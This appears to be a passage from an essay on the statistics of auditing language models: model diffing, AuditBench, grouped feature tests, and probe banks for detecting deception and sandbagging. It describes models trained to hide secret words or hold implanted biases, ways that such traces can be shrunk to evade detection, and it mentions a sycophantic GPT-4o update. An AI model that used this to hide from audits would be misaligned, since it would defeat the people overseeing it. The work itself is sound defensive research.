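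The developers of AuditBench had a similar experience with tools instead of features. Sheshadri and colleagues couldn't afford a full run of the investigating agent for every version of a tool, so they tuned the tools on 12 of the 56 models using cheaper checks without the agent. The tool-to-agent gap shows how poorly such checks can predict the final result. (The final results also include those 12 models, so that part of the evaluation wasn't fresh.)

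### Comparing a model before and after training

In both persona studies, the first stage compared two versions of a model, a technique called *model diffing*. This reduces the number of features to consider, since a feature that didn't change is unlikely to explain new behaviour. In the models that Vetter and colleagues examined, only 7% to 27% of the features changed. This leaves fewer feature descriptions to read, but it saves little data. Cutting a list of 131,072 features to the 7% that changed lowers the amount of data required under a Bonferroni correction by less than a fifth.

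The larger statistical gain comes from running both versions on the same text. Suppose a feature's activation varies from text to text with variance $\sigma^2$ in each version. If the auditor gives each version $N$ different texts, the difference between the two averages has variance $2\sigma^2/N$. If both read the same $N$ texts and their activations have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance is

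$$\frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{N}.$$

With a correlation of 0.95, the comparison needs 20 times fewer texts, because most of the variation in topic and wording cancels.

The texts may not have to be related to the training. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models trained for narrow purposes, such as believing false facts about baking or hiding a secret word. They ran the versions of each model from before and after this training on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They translated these differences into words and also used them to steer the trained model. For the baking model, the words included "culinary", and the steered model wrote about cakes when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

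An AI agent received these results and had to work out the purpose of each model's training. When it could also send five prompts to both versions of the model, it identified at least the broad purpose for 91% of the models. An agent without the activation differences did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. Without any prompts, the first agent still identified 82%. The other 9 points came from using the differences to form hypotheses and then questioning the model about them, which is a small version of exploring and confirming. The agent had more trouble with details, and its fuller descriptions received a grade of 4 or 5 out of 5 for only 30% of the models.

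A comparison of this kind doesn't always require access to activations. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compared only the scores that the two versions assign to each possible next token, and counted which tokens the training had boosted most often. This revealed the purpose of the training better than the activation differences did, and on models with implanted biases, a single pass found tokens related to about a third of the biases. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model describing the differences in behaviour did about as well as an SAE-based method. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) used the models' internals, training one shared list of features for both versions with extra weight on what had changed. On ten narrowly trained models, this method did better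 than methods based on ordinary SAEs and about as well as methods that use no SAE.

A difference between two versions can also be harmless. Training a model on medical advice changes how it represents medicine, whether the advice is good or bad. Vetter and colleagues therefore compared the misaligned model with one trained on good advice in the same field, so that the effects of the field largely cancel. Barez and colleagues describe retraining an SAE in steps, changing the data and the model separately, to see which change produces a new feature.

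### Unusually easy test models

Minder and colleagues present their 91% result partly as a warning. Every training text for the baking model was about baking, so the model could reduce its loss by representing baking even on unrelated text. When the researchers removed this constant difference, predictions got worse on the training texts but better on ordinary text in two of three models, which suggests that the models had overfit.

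Mixing in just one ordinary text for every ten training texts shrank the trace sharply. With equal amounts of each, none of the agents averaged a grade above 2. In one small Llama model, the mixing also weakened the false beliefs. Broad training of the kind that turns a raw model into a chat assistant left little or no readable trace. Kocher and colleagues' method held up better, and it still had the advantage with twice as much ordinary text as training text.

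AuditBench shows how much the training method can matter. The best tool succeeded in 83% to 87% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents, but its average over all the models was 58%. A high success rate on narrowly trained models is therefore weak evidence that a tool would find a failure that arises during months of varied training. The models in the persona studies are also easy cases, since each learned from a few thousand examples in one field.

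### Testing groups of features

An auditor can also narrow a search by testing features in groups, then examining individual features only in the groups that pass. Enkhbayar proposes this for SAEs as future work because the test with fake copies could handle only 512 features at a time.

Suppose the auditor divides the 32,768 features into 256 groups of 128, adds up the squared scores in each group, and applies a Bonferroni correction for 256 tests. If only one feature in a group responds to deception, detecting that group with 80% power takes $N\Delta^2 \approx 85$, because the other 127 features contribute only noise. This is almost three times the 30.4 that a plain search needs. If three features in the group respond equally strongly, the required $N\Delta^2$ per feature falls to about 28, and with ten it falls to about 8.5.

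Grouping therefore saves data only if related features end up together. The persona study is an encouraging example, since three of its four strongest features concern sarcasm. When a failure involves a single feature, grouping makes the search worse. The auditor has to form the groups without looking at the test data, for instance from the features' descriptions or from how often they are active together.

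### Banks of templates

Searching with a bank of templates, as in the matched-filter search for gravitational waves, falls between testing a single hypothesis and searching in every direction. Natarajan and colleagues' probes for 16 kinds of deception are a small bank of such templates for a language model.

Running a bank of all 16 probes and correcting for 16 tests would take about 2.1 times as much data as running only the right one. If the bank contains the right probe, it needs less data than any single probe whose correlation with the true signal is below about 0.7. This makes a bank attractive for detecting deception, because the role-play probe fell well below this level on sandbagging and on the insider-trading reports. If the closest probe in the bank has a correlation of 0.9 with the signal, the bank needs about 2.6 times as much data as the ideal test.

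Physicists can calculate as many waveforms as they like from general relativity, whereas auditors have to build each template from examples. Adding templates weakens the statistical test only slightly, but each one needs its own labelled texts, and a hundred variations on role-play may all miss the same real failure.

### Reserving effort for unlisted failures

None of these methods determines how much of an audit's budget should go to failures that nobody has listed. In the earlier example, the list covers 60% of failures. An open-ended search covers 95%, including everything on the list, and finds 30% of those with the whole budget. Suppose the full budget would give each listed test 99% power. Moving a fifth of it to the search lowers that power to about 97%, which loses 1.1% of all failures. If the search's success builds up as it would over independent attempts, that fifth finds about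 7% of the failures the search can reach. The ones that the listed tests miss amount to 2.5% of all failures.

The exchange is worthwhile because the listed tests were already so powerful that their last observations added little. If the tests had started at 95% power, the loss and the gain would have cancelled almost exactly. These numbers are invented, but they suggest a rule of thumb of bringing the listed tests to about 95% power and then putting most additional effort into searching.

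Developers already do both exploratory and confirmatory work, but they don't always connect the two. Before OpenAI launched the sycophantic GPT-4o update, nobody turned the testers' unease into a hypothesis and tested it. Any time and data set aside for open-ended search therefore have to include enough to test what the search suggests. Once a search has found a failure, later audits can test for that specific failure.
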